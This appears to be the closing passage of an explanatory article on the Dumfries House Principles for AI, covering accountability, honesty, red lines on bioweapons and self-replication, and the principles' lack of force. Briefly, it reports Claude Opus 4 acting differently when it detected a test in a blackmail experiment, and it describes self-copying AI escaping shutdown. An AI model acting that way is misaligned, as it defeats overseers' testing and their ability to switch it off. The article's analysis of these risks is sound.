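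| The principles cover the physical world too | Robots and self-driving cars | Apply the same standards to a robot as to a chatbot |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | None | Build these qualities in from the start and publish evidence of them |
| Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | Burdens include the use of energy, water and land; data centres built without local support may not last | Consult the neighbours of a data centre and pay for the strain it causes |
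| AI can and should create more fulfilling work | Good jobs, and protection for the entry-level roles where young people start | Prefer products that help junior staff to products that replace them |
| AI can and should widen access to education | Especially for poorer young people | Offer good teaching tools to pupils who can't pay |

The first principle doesn't rule out anything a company would otherwise do. It is an odd opening for a document about limits, since readers are expected to accept the industry's main selling point before they reach any of the duties. The principle on work is more demanding than it seems. AI companies sell systems that do the tasks firms used to give to new graduates, so a company that really protected entry-level jobs would have to discourage some of its own customers. A company could fairly reply that employers decide whom to hire.

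In the week of the launch, Faisal reports, the US National Security Agency urged AI laboratories to pause some research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret online. A company that accepted the principle of prudence would need a very good reason to refuse such a request. But the heading doesn't specify who decides what is prudent, so Jensen Huang could endorse it and leave the judgement to each company, while Dario Amodei could endorse it as support for a coordinated slowdown.

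The principle on power deals with the danger that a small group could use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Better engineering can't remove that danger. The principle covers countries as well as companies, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that AI is safe once a government has it.

### Decisions to kill, convict or refuse care

The accountability principle requires that any decision to kill stay with a human. This is the closest the document comes to the September warning that AI might "take life", and it applies most clearly to autonomous weapons. Amodei had already refused to supply Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons, so at least one company could meet this part without changing its policy.

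The rule offers much less protection against the other two ways AI could kill. When a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, a human has already decided to kill, while an AI system that has escaped its operators' control will act without a human decision. Safeguards against both dangers have to work before anyone reaches the decision that the rule reserves for humans.

An AP report carried by ABC News describes the principle more broadly than the principle's own heading does. According to the report, humans must always be in control of AI because the stakes are ultimate. The heading says that human accountability must hold where the stakes are ultimate, so it covers only the gravest cases and requires accountability rather than control. A ship's captain is accountable for a collision that happens while he is asleep in his cabin, even though he isn't steering. The King had asked for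 means of control in September, and making clear who is to blame helps with that only indirectly, by giving the person who might be blamed a reason to stay in control.

Keeping a human in the decision can also become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor signed every refusal, so humans had formally made the decisions. To follow such a rule in practice, a company would have to give the human enough time and information to disagree with the system, and check how often anyone did.

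The right to appeal to a human helps here, since someone who has lost medical care or a school place can ask for a proper review. Thesis9 reports that the right covers the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security. An appeal cannot help someone a weapon has already killed, so a human has to be involved before a lethal decision is carried out.

### Safe, honest and transparent systems

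"By design" means that developers build these qualities in from the start rather than adding them after something goes wrong. *Safe* presumably means that a system doesn't cause serious harm, even when someone tries to misuse it. *Honest* means at least that it doesn't deceive people, and *transparent* means that people can find out what it is doing and why.

Honesty is the most important of the three for control, because safety tests mean little if a model behaves well only when it detects them. A company that promised honest systems would have to show that its models behave the same way whether or not they detect a test, and no company has a reliable way to do that. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it detected a test.

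Transparency is easier, at least about a company's own conduct. In September, for example, OpenAI published accounts of six incidents involving its own models. But a company that discloses its failures may still be unable to prevent them.

The Dumfries House Principles also say that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation by AI. A company can test for such manipulation, for example by studying whether its chatbot pressures lonely teenagers to keep talking.

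Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave the most practical account of what the principles would involve. In a statement that the Ditchley Foundation published with them, he asked engineers to be clear about who is accountable for a system at each stage from design to decommissioning, to test and monitor systems as they change, and to be "equipped to intervene when things go wrong". His statement is much closer to the King's "sufficient means of control" than any of the headings, but it is his own reading of the principles and doesn't commit any company to anything.

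### Red lines for biological weapons and self-replicating systems

The document also supports international red lines, meaning limits that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. These would cover biological weapons and self-replicating systems, presumably AI programs that copy themselves to other computers.

The two dangers match the two main worries in the September speech. Biological weapons are the clearest case of AI in the wrong hands. Self-replication could lead to loss of control, because operators can shut down a system only if they know where it is running. A program that had copied itself to thousands of machines in several countries might survive the loss of any one of them.

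Scientists had proposed similar limits before. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They also wanted to rule out AI that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction. The limits meant more in December 2026 because people from the companies that build such systems had worked on the text.

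The history of biological weapons suggests that a red line for AI still needs a precise definition and a way to catch those who cross it. An international convention has banned these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. Self-replication is awkward to define because companies routinely run many copies of a model at once, and some AI agents start others to help with a task. A sensible red line would probably prohibit only copying that the operator hasn't approved or can't reverse.

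### What force the principles have

The principles have no legal force and carry no penalties, and no organisation checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley writes that the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to set out values and limits that people might use to judge their choices.

The principles have no list of signatories, as Faisal states, and Ditchley's announcement describes company staff as participants and contributors. Thesis9, however, refers to "signatories" and to companies that have put their names to the text. The headline of Gibson (2026), *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, implies that industry leaders have endorsed it, and Faisal's own headline says that Google, Nvidia and OpenAI "agreed" the rules.

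The Guardian reported that the companies had not expressly committed themselves, while palace sources said that taking part showed support. Attendance is some evidence of support, since a company that hated the text could have stayed away from the reception. But supporting a text is different from promising to follow it, and people also join a drafting process to soften the wording or to meet the King. OpenAI is the only company quoted in Ditchley's announcement. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said that the company welcomed the principles and that developers had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress", which is a stronger statement than anything in the ten headings.

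A signature would matter even on a voluntary text, because a company that only "welcomes" a principle has promised nothing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies put their names to commitments on the safety of advanced AI, and promised to publish plans for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Some missed the deadline, to their embarrassment, and outsiders could see which ones because the commitments had names and a date. Breaking a public promise can also have legal consequences in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can treat it as deception.

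The Times called the text a "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Thesis9 objects that Magna Carta had real consequences for those who agreed to it. Its enforcement clause let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word, but the Pope annulled the charter within about ten weeks. Magna Carta became important because later kings reissued it and people kept quoting it against those in power. A weak start therefore doesn't prove that the Dumfries House text will fail, but this history suggests that its influence would depend on people outside the companies who were willing to use it.

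### Criticism and replies

Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but doubted that they were enough. According to Thesis9, he told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happened, citing recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could soon break the encryption protecting online data. He also complained that governments had been using incentives to attract AI firms while the firms themselves warned of the risks of their products.

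Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind treated the lack of regulation almost as an advantage. He valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to what he called deeper human questions about values, people's relationship with technology and international cooperation. He argued that AI should be a tool for science, not an unaccountable, fully autonomous or conscious entity, and said technologists could not settle such questions alone. He and Russell agree on that last point. But people can pass laws while they discuss values, and discussion doesn't stop a company that ignores those values.

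Hassabis spoke more directly about safety. He said that people needed "the time and space to get the science right", that the window for doing so was shrinking, and that safety and security research needed roughly ten times the resources and talent. This would have made a good principle, because anyone could check a tenfold increase. He didn't say who should pay for it.

Another objection is that the companies helped write the standards by which others will judge them, which probably explains why so many of the headings are comfortable for them. In the companies' defence, the people who build AI know best which limits are workable, and academics and civil society groups also took part. A practical version of Russell's worry is that a voluntary text lets ministers put off a law. There was little sign of this in December, when Burnham was asking for international "guardrails" in the same week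 as the Principles.

Ditchley's stated aim of building trust in AI is open to question too. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that the aim should be trustworthiness, because it is a mistake to trust something that doesn't deserve it. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story", and the King said they could never be the final word. Both answers are reasonable for a first text, but they will become less convincing if nothing more specific follows.

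### The September requests and the principles

| September request | Closest principle | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient means of control before it is all too late" | Prudence; human accountability; safe, honest and transparent design; the red lines | Partly; no deadline, and no test of what is sufficient |
| "Fundamental principles" to guide AI | The whole document | There is now a text, but no company has signed it and outsiders would struggle to prove a breach |
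| Benefits "with safety at its heart" | Safe, honest and transparent design | Partly; the heading does not put safety ahead of profit or speed |
| "International cooperation and consensus" | None of the ten headings | Only the red lines call for it |
| AI in the service of "humanity, community and the natural world" | Service to human beings and the environment; fair shares; work; education | The fullest answer, though a general one |

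Ditchley also answers only part of the King's sentence about "our destiny" and "our souls". It describes humanity as "the author of the human story", which is close to his point about destiny. But it openly leaves aside what it would mean for people's sense of self if humans were no longer the only source of advanced intelligence, which is much closer to what he said about souls.

International cooperation may depend more on Burnham than on the principles. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and he wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester that November, though he has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. He will need support from the United States, which had been asking the G20 not to set up any system for governing AI. China is also a member, but Ditchley names no Chinese company among those that worked on the principles.
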